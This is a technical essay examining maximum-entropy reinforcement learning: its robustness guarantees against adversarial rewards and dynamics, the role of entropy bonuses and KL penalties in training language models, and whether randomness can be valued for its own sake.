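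In longer problems, the result also requires some policy to produce trajectories in proportion to √p, which random dynamics can prevent. The proof shows that a suitable reward exists but gives no general method for finding it. If success depends only on the last state and action, the reward is ½ ln p at the last step and zero before that.

### An adversary who changes the rewards

The second result comes from a property of KL divergence. If an agent follows policy π, the average of −ln q(a | s) for any other policy q is H(π) + KL(π ‖ q). This is smallest when q equals π, so

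E[ Σ r ] + α × (summed entropy of π) = min over q of E[ Σ ( r − α ln q(a | s) ) ]

The right-hand side describes a game. The agent chooses π, and then an adversary who knows π chooses q and replaces each reward r with r − α ln q. Since the equation holds for every π, the policy with the highest maximum-entropy score also has the best worst-case reward in this game.

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with two actions that have rewards of 2 and 1. At α = 1, the maximum-entropy policy takes the first action 73% of the time, and the adversary's best reply gives both actions a reward of 2.31. If the agent always took the first action, the adversary would leave that action's reward unchanged, and the agent would get 2.

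But −ln q is never negative, so this adversary can only raise rewards. The set excludes the original rewards of 2 and 1, under which the policy averages 1.73, less than the "guaranteed" 2.31. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) therefore warn in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that maximum-entropy training on a reward does not make the policy robust with respect to that same reward.

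*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) disputes this conclusion. It replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a uniform policy, which subtracts α ln n from the objective when there are n actions. The adversary can then choose any rewards r′ for which the average of exp((r − r′)/α) over the actions is at most 1. These include the original rewards. In the example, the policy stays the same, but its worst-case reward is now 1.62, compared with 1.31 for always taking the first action.

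In the original version, raising the temperature α puzzlingly shrinks the set, because the adversary has to add more to the rewards. With the KL penalty, raising α enlarges the set. The adversary can lower one of the two rewards by almost 0.69 at α = 1 and by almost 6.9 at α = 10.

However, the two versions favour different policies when states have different numbers of actions. In the one-or-ten example, the repaired guarantee applies to the policy that goes right 11.9% of the time, not to the one that favours the larger room.

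### Whether the adversary fits the task

Someone worried about wrong rewards would normally start with the errors they expect. If each reward in the two rooms could be off by up to 0.5 in either direction, going left guarantees 1.5 and going right guarantees only −0.5, so the robust choice is left, as in ordinary reward maximization. The maximum-entropy policy favors going right because its adversary must make the ten worthless actions there worth at least 2.30 on average.

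The KL version is less strange, but it still requires the errors to be related in a particular way. In the choice between 2 and 1 with α = 1, an adversary who lowers the first reward by 0.5 has to raise the second by at least 1.05. A designer's mistakes would follow this rule only by coincidence.

The set of rewards was therefore derived from the entropy term, not chosen for the task. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the same construction gives an adversary for any convex penalty on the policy, including penalties that lead to different behaviour, so the fact that entropy has an adversary is not a reason to prefer it. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* instead starts with a set of possible rewards and dynamics and derives the penalty from it.

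Eysenbach and Levine also prove that for any chosen set of rewards, some reward function makes the maximum-entropy policy the best worst-case policy. Their construction sets this reward function to ln π\*, where π\* is the best worst-case policy itself, so one has to solve the problem first. A more practical version searches for a reward function whose adversary covers every reward in the chosen set. On ten small problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions, it reached 91% of the best worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing uniformly at random and 56% for taking the action with the highest minimum reward. The last method did poorly because an adversary can easily exploit a deterministic choice. The practical version does let the designer choose the adversary, but the extra search provides the protection, and the entropy bonus only helps to implement it.

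### Changed dynamics

The 2021 paper extends the argument to an adversary who changes the dynamics from p to p̃. Changing a transition's probability multiplies the weight of every trajectory that contains it by p̃/p. In the log weight, this factor becomes an added term, ln p̃ − ln p, which has the same form as a change in reward. The previous result then applies to the action and next state together instead of the action alone.

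The price of this step is that the agent has to train on a different, "pessimistic" reward. For an episode of T steps with positive rewards, it is

(1/T) ln r(s, a) + H( p(· | s, a) )

The logarithm makes low rewards count for more. Rewards of 5 and 5 have the same total as rewards of 1 and 9, but their average logarithm is 1.61 instead of 1.10. The second term favours transitions that are already random, which are harder for an adversary to exploit. Computing it requires a model of the dynamics, unless the noise is the same everywhere, which makes the term constant.

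The adversary has a budget ε, which limits the average along the policy's trajectories of

Σ over steps of ln Σ over a, s′ of [ p(s′ | s, a) / p̃(s′ | s, a) ]

The adversary can use its budget ε to change the dynamics a lot in a few states or a little in many. Eysenbach and Levine prove that, with discrete actions, ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy. A target entropy, like the one in soft actor-critic, therefore sets a minimum size for the set of dynamics the adversary can choose from.

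The paper's lower bound on the worst-case score is T × exp(maximum-entropy score on the pessimistic reward). As printed, this formula omits the budget, ε. For example, when an agent chooses once between two actions that both give a reward of 1 and have deterministic outcomes, a uniformly random policy has a maximum-entropy score of 1.69 whatever the dynamics, but the printed lower bound is 2. Subtracting ε, which is at least ln 2, inside the exponential lowers the bound to 1 or less.

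*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that earlier analyses left out either the budget or the temperature, and its own formulas include both. With the budget included, a larger set of changes comes with a weaker guarantee, so more entropy doesn't simply mean more protection.

The same paper proves that entropy can never exactly equal robustness to changed dynamics. If every step pays the same reward, changing the dynamics can't change the return, so the correct penalty is zero. A penalty that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics is the same whatever the rewards are, so it would have to be zero in every problem. Entropy can still provide a lower bound, which is all the 2021 theorem states.

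### Obstacles, shoves and misplaced holes

In the best-known experiment, Eysenbach and Levine trained two agents without obstacles to push a puck to a goal with a simulated robot arm, then placed three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide, across the usual path. The agents ran the same soft actor-critic code and differed only in temperature, with α = 0.01 for one and α = 0.00001 for the other. Over 100 test episodes, the higher-temperature agent often got round the blocks because it had learned many routes to the goal. The other agent had learned one route and almost always hit them. This is good evidence that entropy made the difference here.

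Other tests changed different parts of the task:

| Task | Change after training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | The button appears closer or farther away | The agent with α = 10 succeeded more often than one with almost no entropy |
| Pushing a puck | A random shove moves the puck after 20 steps | Only the agent with the largest α coped with larger shoves |
| Inserting a peg | A search finds the worst position for the hole | Both agents coped with small shifts, only the maximum-entropy agent with 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither with more |
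| Simulated walking and running | The robot's mass changes | With a large α, at least as good as two methods designed for robustness |

In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy agent acted almost deterministically near a penalized region and more randomly after passing it, so it often got round a new obstacle. An ordinary policy with the same amount of noise added everywhere could also get round the obstacle, but the noise sent the agent into the penalized region.

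These tests are better evidence for the practical claim than for the theorem. The experimental details describe the tasks' usual rewards, not pessimistic ones, and the navigation task has negative rewards, whose logarithm is undefined. In a separate test of changed rewards, only the maximum-entropy agent did well against the worst-case reward r − ln π. But the average of r − ln π is the maximum-entropy objective, so the test mainly confirms that the algorithm maximises that objective.

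Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness appears only at relatively large values of α. Zhang and colleagues found that a large α also makes the entropy bonus override the reward in tasks that need precise actions. Eysenbach and Levine don't claim that maximum-entropy training is the best robust method, and they leave open whether it protects against the sets of disturbances that control engineers normally use.

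### Later tests

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeated the obstacle test with a bonus for the entropy of visited states. For each kind of entropy, it used the largest bonus that reduced normal performance by less than 5%, and it trained 25 agents per method. Action entropy helped in a grid with small scattered obstacles, where it did slightly better than state entropy. When a large wall blocked part of the grid, or stood between the puck and its goal, agents with the state bonus did much better. Random actions tend to vary the agent's path around a single route, and a large wall can block all those variations at once. The state-entropy agents also had a small action-entropy bonus to stabilise training, and their advantage disappeared when the algorithm estimated state entropy from too few episodes.

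Entropy can also increase exposure to bad luck. Suppose a safe action pays 10, and a gamble pays 9.99 on average but can lose a very large amount. An ordinary agent takes the safe action, while a maximum-entropy agent with temperature α = 1 gambles almost half the time. The paper generalises this example to show that, at any temperature, the average of the maximum-entropy agent's worst outcomes can be worse than the ordinary agent's by any amount. The example depends on the safe action having the slightly higher mean, because the ordinary agent would always take the gamble if it paid 10.01 on average.

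Neither of the 2021 theorems directly addresses another kind of disturbance, noisy observations. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, added Gaussian noise to what agents observed in chaotic systems. They found a relationship between entropy regularisation and robustness to this noise, and linked it to measures of the learned policy's complexity.

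Liu, Summa and colleagues pointed out in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) that the entropy adversary's set contains many rewards that rank policies identically, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state, changes every policy's return by the same amount. Their method learns a Φ that removes this redundant part of the reward before training the policy. With the usual rewards, it raised average returns across eight tasks by 17.6% over ordinary entropy regularisation.

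They also trained the agents on wrong rewards and tested them on the correct one. Random changes to the training reward sometimes made it worthwhile for a simulated walker to move backwards. With the largest changes, the return of the entropy-regularised agent fell from about 2,860 to −260, and their method raised it only to −188. The redundant part of the reward doesn't affect which policy has the highest maximum-entropy score, so the improvement must come from easier training, not from a more robust objective. The main comparison has no agent without regularisation, so it doesn't show whether entropy gave the walker any protection.

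## Entropy bonuses in the training of language models

When reinforcement learning trains a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. Unless the model uses outside tools, each action has a single known result, so inference cannot overestimate the chance of a lucky outcome. The model usually receives its reward at the end of an answer. The reward may come from a second model trained to predict which of two texts people prefer, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code.

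### The reference model as the action prior

Training starts from a pretrained model that already writes fluent text. Many methods penalise departures from this reference model, π_ref, and so maximise

E[r(y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is a complete answer and λ is the weight of the penalty. The reference model is the action prior here and λ is the temperature, so the optimum is

π(y) = (1/Z) × π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/λ )

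A uniform prior over tokens would give a random string the same probability as a sentence of the same length. The reference model is a far more informative prior, but the optimal policy also inherits its relative probabilities for equally rewarded answers. Suppose the reference model gives the usual correct solution to a problem a probability of 9%, an unusual correct solution 1%, and wrong answers 90% in total. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. At λ = 0.1, the optimal policy is right 99.96% of the time, but the usual solution is still nine times as likely as the unusual one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering λ doesn't change this ratio, because both solutions have the same reward.

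When rewards do differ, a low λ magnifies the difference. At λ = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 makes one of two otherwise equally likely answers about 22,000 times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the objective, whichever algorithm optimises it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes instead that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference model does. The proof is correct, but it establishes only that each probability is above zero, which is true even of an answer that appears once in 22,000 samples.

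### Adding an entropy bonus

Now add an entropy bonus with weight α. As with any action prior, −KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals the policy's entropy plus the average of ln π_ref, so collecting the entropy terms gives

E[r(y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + α H(π) = E[ r(y) + λ ln π_ref(y) ] + (α + λ) H(π)

The right-hand side is a maximum-entropy objective with temperature α + λ and reward r + λ ln π_ref. Its optimum is therefore a softmax:

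π(y) ∝ exp( (r(y) + λ ln π_ref(y)) / (α + λ) ) = π_ref(y)^(λ/(α+λ)) × exp( r(y)/(α+λ) )

The bonus weakens the effect of the reward and raises every reference probability to the same power, which is less than 1. This flattens the whole distribution, so rare mistakes gain probability along with rare solutions. The flattening does not favor the unlikely answers that are worth trying.

In the example, setting α = λ = 0.1 gives a power of ½. The usual solution is then only three times as likely as the unusual one, but wrong answers can also become much more likely. If they consist of 9,000 equally likely mistakes, the probability of a correct answer falls from 99.96% to 40%, and with a million it falls to 6%. Raising λ to 0.2 without a bonus would weaken the reward by the same amount, but the model would still be right 94% of the time. Most of the drop therefore comes from flattening the prior.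 The one-or-ten example shows the same effect with ten worthless options instead of thousands.

Removing the KL penalty while keeping the entropy bonus sets λ to zero, so the reference model disappears from the formula. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r/α) over all possible strings, and the pretrained model affects only where training starts.

### Training as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derive the penalised objective from control as inference in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, using the pretrained model as the prior. If the reward r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, conditioning on optimality gives the pretrained model's distribution over texts, given that they are inoffensive. Training with a KL penalty approximates this posterior.

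They argue that the ordinary objective is wrong for language models even when the reward is perfect, because it would make the model write only the highest-scoring text. They also note that maximising reward without a KL term degrades the text, while some methods that minimise a divergence without maximising reward work well. They infer that the usual method, which combines the two, succeeds because of the divergence and not the reward maximisation.

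Later results on reasoning tasks weaken that inference. The company Mistral removed the KL penalty when it trained its first reasoning model, described in *Magistral* (2025). Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. A narrow distribution does less harm when a problem has one checkable answer than when users want varied prose. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that even in training on human preferences, an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. Müller and Cayci's result on early stopping would predict this.

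Under the Bayesian reading, the reward designer has to supply a log-likelihood, so the scale of the reward matters. At λ = 0.1, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one treats correctness as evidence favouring an answer by about 22,000 to 1, even if the designer chose those values only for convenience. Korbak and colleagues absorb λ into the reward in their derivation, and they acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings. The likelihood also doesn't have to be an exponential of the reward. For a strict rule, such as never writing a curse word, they suggest giving violations zero probability and leaving the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

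Their view does separate choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one. The 40% success rate in the example above comes from choosing the wrong target, so a better optimiser wouldn't fix it.

### Entropy collapse

Many reasoning models are trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each problem, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and usually dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. Entropy collapse is a sharp fall, early in training, in the entropy of the model's next-token choices. If the answers in a group are then all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Training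 may also raise accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive an approximate rule for the change in entropy at each token:

change in H ∝ −E[ π(a) × advantage(a) × ( ln π(a) − average ln π ) ]

Reinforcing a correct token that a model already picks 90% of the time lowers entropy by making the model more predictable, while reinforcing one it picks 10% of the time raises entropy at first. Pretrained models tend to favour tokens that turn out well, so reinforcement usually lowers entropy. In one set of experiments, GRPO reduced entropy by nearly 90%.

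Sampling makes the problem worse. In the earlier example, the exact optimum keeps the two correct solutions at nine to one. But if a sampled group contains nine copies of the usual solution and one of the unusual one, the usual solution gets nine times as much reinforcement. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) shows that in a simple model with one adjustable score per type of answer, this difference in counts widens the ratio at every update.

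Some of the collapse comes from details of the algorithm. GRPO clips its updates by no longer pushing a token's probability once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) finds that the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it. Petrenko and colleagues add that rounding log-probabilities to 16 bits makes the upper limit take effect too early and the lower one too late. After they fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise number format, the entropy of one algorithm rose on a task where it had collapsed.

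An entropy bonus seemed the natural remedy, since it directly opposes the fall in entropy and had long been common in policy-gradient methods. There was also evidence linking entropy to good reasoning. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words such as "because" and "however", and where models checked or corrected their own work. This correlation doesn't show that more entropy at every token would produce more checking. The paper's method gives extra credit to tokens chosen at uncertain points but blocks the gradient through the entropy term, so the model gets no direct reward for becoming less certain.

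### Tests of the plain bonus

Mistral tried an entropy bonus on a model with 3 billion parameters. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the model was trained on mathematics problems alone, but the same coefficient made entropy rise sharply on a mixture of mathematics and programming problems. No fixed weight suited both datasets, just as soft actor-critic needed different reward scales for different robots. Raising the upper clipping limit worked better in both cases, maintaining entropy on the mathematics data and letting it fall on the mixture.

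In October 2026, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, blamed the size of the vocabulary. Their example, the model Qwen2.5-7B, has 152,064 tokens, of which on average fewer than five have a probability above one in a million. The gradient of the entropy contains a factor of 1 + ln π(a), which is large for all the others. If V is the number of tokens, at least V − 1/δ of them have a probability below δ, so these factors add up to at least

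(V − 1/δ) × |1 + ln δ|

With δ = 0.001, that is about 890,000 for a single token position, and the total grows with the length of the answer.

This sum doesn't measure how far the model moves, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. A softmax policy barely responds to a push on a token with a probability of one in a million, as in Mei and colleagues' analysis of plateaus. The optimum is a clearer reason for concern. A uniformly random token has entropy ln 152,064, or 11.9, so a coefficient of 0.05 gives it a bonus of 0.60. If a correct answer has a reward of 1 and there is no KL penalty, two random tokens add more to the objective than a correct answer. Reasoning traces run to thousands of tokens, so the best policy under this objective writes gibberish. Training may stay far from that optimum for a long time because unlikely tokens respond so weakly, which could help explain why a bonus can seem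 harmless until entropy explodes. Hu and colleagues saw training fail at a coefficient of 0.05, with the policy degrading to a uniform distribution over tokens.

A bonus can also succeed in raising entropy without helping the model. Jin and colleagues trained three models for 900 steps, with 16 answers per problem, and measured how often at least one of several answers was correct. GRPO with an entropy bonus kept entropy high but did poorly on this measure in mathematics. They explain the result by splitting the entropy of an answer into three parts. If p is the probability of success,

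H(answer) = H(success or failure) + p × H(answer, if correct) + (1 − p) × H(answer, if wrong)

An entropy bonus doesn't distinguish between variety among correct answers and variety among wrong ones. Suppose one model gives two correct answers probabilities of 49% and 1%, and two wrong answers 25% each. A second model gives the correct answers 25% each, and the wrong answers 49% and 1%. Both models are right half the time and have an entropy of 1.09 nats, so they receive the same bonus, but only the second regularly produces both correct answers.

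### What replaced the plain bonus

The simplest replacement is asymmetric clipping, which raises the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability when they lead to correct answers. Mistral adjusted this limit by hand between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep entropy steady. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found asymmetric clipping inadequate for a search agent and turned to Clip-Cov, which blocks updates for the few tokens that reduce entropy most.

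Other methods set a target for entropy, as the automatic version of soft actor-critic does. One method tested in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adjusts the coefficient to keep entropy above its level before training, which was 0.3657 in one setting. Petrenko and colleagues also aim for the initial level, but their controllers can either raise or lower entropy. REPO multiplies each token's centred log-probability by a coefficient and subtracts the result from the token's advantage. The controller doubles this coefficient when entropy is below the target and halves it when entropy is above. If the coefficient becomes small enough, its sign flips, and REPO then pushes entropy down. ADAPO instead moves the upper clipping limit between 0.2 and 0.32.

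They tested these methods on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks by operating simulated apps. Both controllers beat the algorithms they modified. Models that kept more entropy over the course of training were also more accurate, especially on AppWorld, while entropy in the last few steps mattered little. When they moved models from one task to the other, GRPO models learned poorly in the second stage, while REPO models kept exploring. Yet the best AppWorld scores, 79% and 71% on its two test sets, came from an algorithm with no entropy control that used fresh answers for every update and the more precise number format. Controllers therefore help partly by compensating for the reuse of old answers.

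One version of REPO is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus, estimated from the sampled tokens to save memory. It differs from the plain bonus in that the controller keeps changing the coefficient.

A third approach ties the extra credit to correctness. ExPPO, the method Jin and colleagues propose, measures how improbable each answer was per token, compared with the rest of its group, and then rescales the advantages without changing their signs. If a quarter of the answers in a group are correct and the rescaling is at half its maximum strength, a markedly unusual correct answer might get 1.3 times its normal credit and a markedly common one 0.9 times, before a final rescaling of the whole group. ExPPO still penalizes unusual mistakes, but less than common ones. It outperformed GRPO, with and without the bonus, on all three models, both in mathematics and on a set of other subjects.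 However, Qwen2.5-7B without any of this training remained competitive when it could make many attempts.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. In the earlier example, adding 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22, to the reward for the unusual correct solution would make both solutions equally likely at λ = 0.1, without making any mistake more likely. In SAGE, Lee and colleagues instead change the prior, multiplying the reference distribution by a factor that favours less explored lines of reasoning. They keep the KL penalty because they consider it a safeguard against models that exploit flaws in the reward. This danger is smaller when a program can reliably check the answer.

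Hu and colleagues' replacement adds a random number to the prompt for half of the responses in each group. It penalises entropy on the numbered prompts twice as heavily as it rewards entropy on the original ones. The aim is for different numbers to lead to different but confident answers. If both halves have the same entropy, the net effect is to reward lower entropy. Across four models, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 0.2 to 4.0 percentage points higher than with GRPO.

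In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026), Yu, Li and Wu compared six training objectives at two model sizes, with one run each. The ranking by accuracy didn't follow the ranking by entropy. One objective drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still scored 71.0% on a standard mathematics test with the larger model, compared with 77.2% for the best objective. In all 12 final models, entropy was higher in wrong answers than in correct ones. The Clip-Cov objective did best on average with the smaller model, but with the larger one its accuracy on the same test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Yu, Li and Wu call overall entropy "an ambiguous diagnostic rather than an objective to maximize".

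The newer methods mostly use entropy as a control signal. Their designers judge them by accuracy and by success over repeated attempts. Several of the methods also lower entropy when it rises too far, which a designer who valued entropy for itself would have no reason to do.

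## Whether randomness can be worth wanting for its own sake

Randomness can make optimisation easier, help an agent explore and make it more robust, but in each case it is a means to something else. With a fixed entropy bonus, the agent keeps giving up reward for randomness even when it has nothing left to learn and faces no threat. That makes sense as a final goal only if randomness is worth something in itself. Eysenbach and Levine note that the axioms of utility theory can motivate ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas the maximum-entropy version "has no such fundamental motivation".

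### The independence axiom

The entropy bonus conflicts with the independence axiom. This axiom requires that if someone considers A at least as good as B, then for any third outcome C and any probability p, they also consider getting A with probability p and C otherwise at least as good as getting B with probability p and C otherwise. The chance of C is the same in both gambles, so it shouldn't affect the comparison.

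Suppose A and B are equally good, and let C be B. Tossing a coin between A and B must then be as good as tossing a coin between B and B, which always gives B. A person who satisfies the axiom can be indifferent to the coin toss but can't strictly prefer it to both A and B.

A maximum-entropy agent strictly prefers randomness. If two actions each give a reward of r, choosing either one for certain scores r, while choosing between them with equal probability scores r + α ln 2. With α = 1, the agent would give up as much as 0.69 of reward to randomise. Even when the actions aren't equally good, as in the earlier choice between rewards of 2 and 1, the best mixture scores more than the better action alone.

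Some theories of choice drop the independence axiom and allow a taste for gambles. But a theory that ranks gambles only by their outcomes and probabilities still doesn't fit the entropy bonus, which counts only randomness in the agent's own choices. Suppose an agent can either pick between two outcomes at random, with equal probability, or press a button that makes a machine pick between them by tossing a fair coin. The outcomes and probabilities are the same, but an agent that is certain to press the button earns no bonus.

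One reply is that policies can be valuable in themselves, so "I chose A at random" is a different outcome from "I chose A deliberately". The entropy bonus is then consistent with the independence axiom, but if every way of choosing counts as a separate outcome, so is any ranking of policies. The bonus also depends on what the agent might have done. An agent that goes left receives a bonus of 0.69 if it had a 50% chance of going left and 4.6 if it had a 1% chance, even though the same events took place.

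People sometimes value a lottery for a good reason. A parent with one toy and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the toy to either child, because the toss is fair. The entropy bonus does not measure this fairness. If a neighbour tossed the coin and the parent followed the result, the lottery would be just as fair, but the bonus would be zero because the parent's own choice would not be random. If the parent chose at random between two identical tins of soup, with equal probability, the bonus would be α ln 2, even though fairness gives no reason to randomise there.

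### Predicting an agent and advising one

The principle of maximum entropy began as a rule for forming beliefs. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only certain averages should adopt the most random distribution consistent with them, since any other would assume something the person doesn't know. If all we know about a die is that its average roll is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the rule gives a six a probability of 35% and a one a probability of 5%. These probabilities describe our information about the die and give us no reason to want the die to be as random as possible.

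Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied the rule to human behaviour in 2008, and Ziebart extended it to random environments in 2010. An observer records some averages from a person's behaviour, such as the average share of a driver's route that is on motorways. The observer picks the most random model of the person's choices that reproduces those averages. The solution is an exponential of a weighted sum of the recorded features, and this sum serves as a reward.

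Suppose an observer of the one-or-ten example knows only that someone's average return is 1.5. The person must go left 75% of the time, and the maximum-entropy rule spreads the other 25% evenly over the ten actions on the right. A maximum-entropy agent with α = 0.59 would behave the same way. But the person may want only reward and go right by mistake when too tired to read the signs. If the observer found out when the person was tired, the predictions would become less random, although the person's goals would be the same. A person who adopted the original prediction as a plan would deliberately lose 0.5 of reward per visit to act as randomly as an uninformed observer predicted.

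The argument for maximum entropy depends on having a limited set of facts about someone else's behaviour. A designer who writes down a reward has no such facts to match, so Blumenthal and colleagues call maximum entropy a postulate in that setting.

### Axioms for random choice

Axioms of a different kind do lead to an entropy term. Pitis obtains one from conditions on consistent choice, and economists had earlier asked what consistency means for people who choose at random. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study people who choose probabilities p(z) for the items on a menu so as to maximise

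Σ [ u(z) p(z) − c(p(z)) ]

where u is utility and c is a convex cost. If c(p) = αp ln p, this is expected utility plus α times entropy, and the choice probabilities are a softmax.

They prove that a person's choices fit this formula, for some u and c, exactly when they satisfy a condition called acyclicity. It follows that someone who chooses tea more often than coffee from one menu must do so from every menu that offers both, and that if adding items to a menu makes tea less likely to be chosen, it can't make coffee more likely. The entropy cost requires a stronger condition, that the ratio between the probabilities of tea and coffee is the same on every menu that offers both. Duplicate action labels cause trouble because of this condition, since each new label takes probability from all the other actions in proportion to their probabilities.

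These axioms define what makes random choice consistent, but they give no reason to choose randomly. The main theorem assumes that every item has a positive probability of being chosen. When Fudenberg and colleagues drop this assumption and weaken acyclicity to match, a person who always picks the item with the highest utility also satisfies the axioms.

Evidence suggests that people randomise on purpose. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large majority of subjects chose different options when asked the same question several times in a row, even though they knew it would be repeated, and 29% chose to pay for a coin toss between the options. This looks like the preference for randomising that the independence axiom rules out, but when asked afterwards, subjects typically said they hadn't known which option was best and didn't want to commit to one.

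That explanation treats randomness as a hedge. Fudenberg and colleagues show that their formula also describes someone who is unsure of their own utilities and randomizes to guard against the worst case, much like the agent facing an adversary who changes the rewards. People may also accept some mistakes because choosing carefully takes effort. In both cases, the reason for acting randomly would disappear if the person had better information or could choose carefully without effort.

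The reason for randomness matters when there are later choices. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) models the value of a future menu of n items using its entropy minus κ ln n, where κ measures dislike of large menus. Changing κ doesn't affect how someone chooses among final outcomes, but it does affect which menus they seek. In the one-or-ten example with α = 1 and no discounting, the probability of going right is 57.5% if κ = 0, 30.0% if κ = 0.5 and 11.9% if κ = 1.

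Only κ = 0 matches the maximum-entropy objective. A person with κ = 0 always wants more options, however bad, and prefers to decide early. At κ = 1, a second item that is as good as the first adds nothing, and the person prefers to put decisions off. κ = 1 is more natural for someone whose randomness comes from mistakes, because every extra option is another chance to choose badly. Random choices from a single menu are therefore not evidence that a person would seek out opportunities to choose randomly.

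### Probability matching

Eysenbach and Levine also find support in animals and people that match probabilities. If food appears on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%, a subject that matches probabilities will look left 70% of the time. It will find the food on 58% of its attempts, but would find it on 70% by always looking left. They cite reports of probability matching in ants, bees, fish, ducks, pigeons and humans. In one comparison, Yale students nearly always matched, while rats almost always chose the better side.

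Eysenbach and Levine treat matching as equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, but the equivalence depends on the reward. If the reward is the chance of finding food, a softmax needs α = 0.47 to produce the 70–30 split. With the same α, a subject facing odds of 90–10 would choose the better side only 84% of the time, not the 90% that matching requires. The equivalence holds at all odds if α = 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the chance of finding food, but the logarithm then needs its own justification.

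Matching also has explanations that don't involve valuing randomness. Students who suspected a pattern in the sequence would switch sides to try to follow it. For animals that feed in groups, spreading out can be the best response to competition. If one site has 70% of the food and 70% of the animals go there, every animal gets the same share, and none would gain by moving. Eysenbach and Levine say that the root cause of matching is still an open question.

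### A reward for any policy

A close fit between behaviour and a maximum-entropy model is weak evidence in any case, because some reward makes almost any behaviour fit. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability in every state, and set the reward to

r(s, a) = α ln π(a | s)

The maximum-entropy score of any other policy q is then

E_q[ Σ ( α ln π(a_t | s_t) − α ln q(a_t | s_t) ) ] = −α E_q[ Σ KL( q(· | s_t) ‖ π(· | s_t) ) ]

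A KL divergence is never negative, so no policy can score above zero. The policy π scores zero, and any policy that differs from π in a state it reaches scores less. The proof holds for every positive α and for both random and deterministic dynamics.

For example, suppose an agent at the fork goes right 99% of the time and then picks evenly among the ten actions in the right-hand room. With α = 1, this policy is optimal if the reward is −0.01 for going right, −4.61 for going left and −2.30 for each action in the room. If we swap the first two rewards, the optimal policy goes left 99% of the time instead. Finite rewards can't make a deterministic policy optimal, but they can make it optimal to take one action 99.9999% of the time.

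The ordinary objective can also make any policy optimal, since all policies tie when every reward is zero. But in a fully observed problem it can't make a random policy the only optimal one. The maximum-entropy objective can, which makes it more flexible for describing behaviour. For the same reason, it doesn't single out any particular way of acting until someone has fixed the reward and the temperature α on other grounds. If we know the rewards in advance, say because they are sums of money, and hold α constant across several problems, the model makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

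### Path entropy as the only goal

One case for valuing randomness removes reward altogether. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose the maximum occupancy principle, which holds that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as many future paths as possible. On this view, food is valuable because it lets an animal keep moving, and survival because death leaves no further paths.

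They define the gain from a transition as a function C(p) of its probability. They require that C falls as p rises, that it changes smoothly, and that the expected gain from a two-step path is the sum of the expected gains from its steps. The only function that meets these conditions is −k ln p, for some positive k, and its average is entropy. The agent therefore maximises

E[ Σ γ^t ( α H(actions) + β H(next states) ) ]

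They set β = 0 in most of their simulations, which makes this the discounted maximum-entropy objective with every reward set to zero. The value of α then has no effect on the best policy, because there is no reward to weigh against entropy. The theorem shows that entropy is the right measure of occupancy under these conditions, but the claim that agents should maximise occupancy is an assumption.

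The simulations produce surprisingly purposeful behaviour:

- In a grid of four rooms with food in the corners, the agent visited all the rooms and headed straight for food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating mostly stayed near one food source, and a random walker starved early.
- A simulated mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to get at the food behind it, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time.
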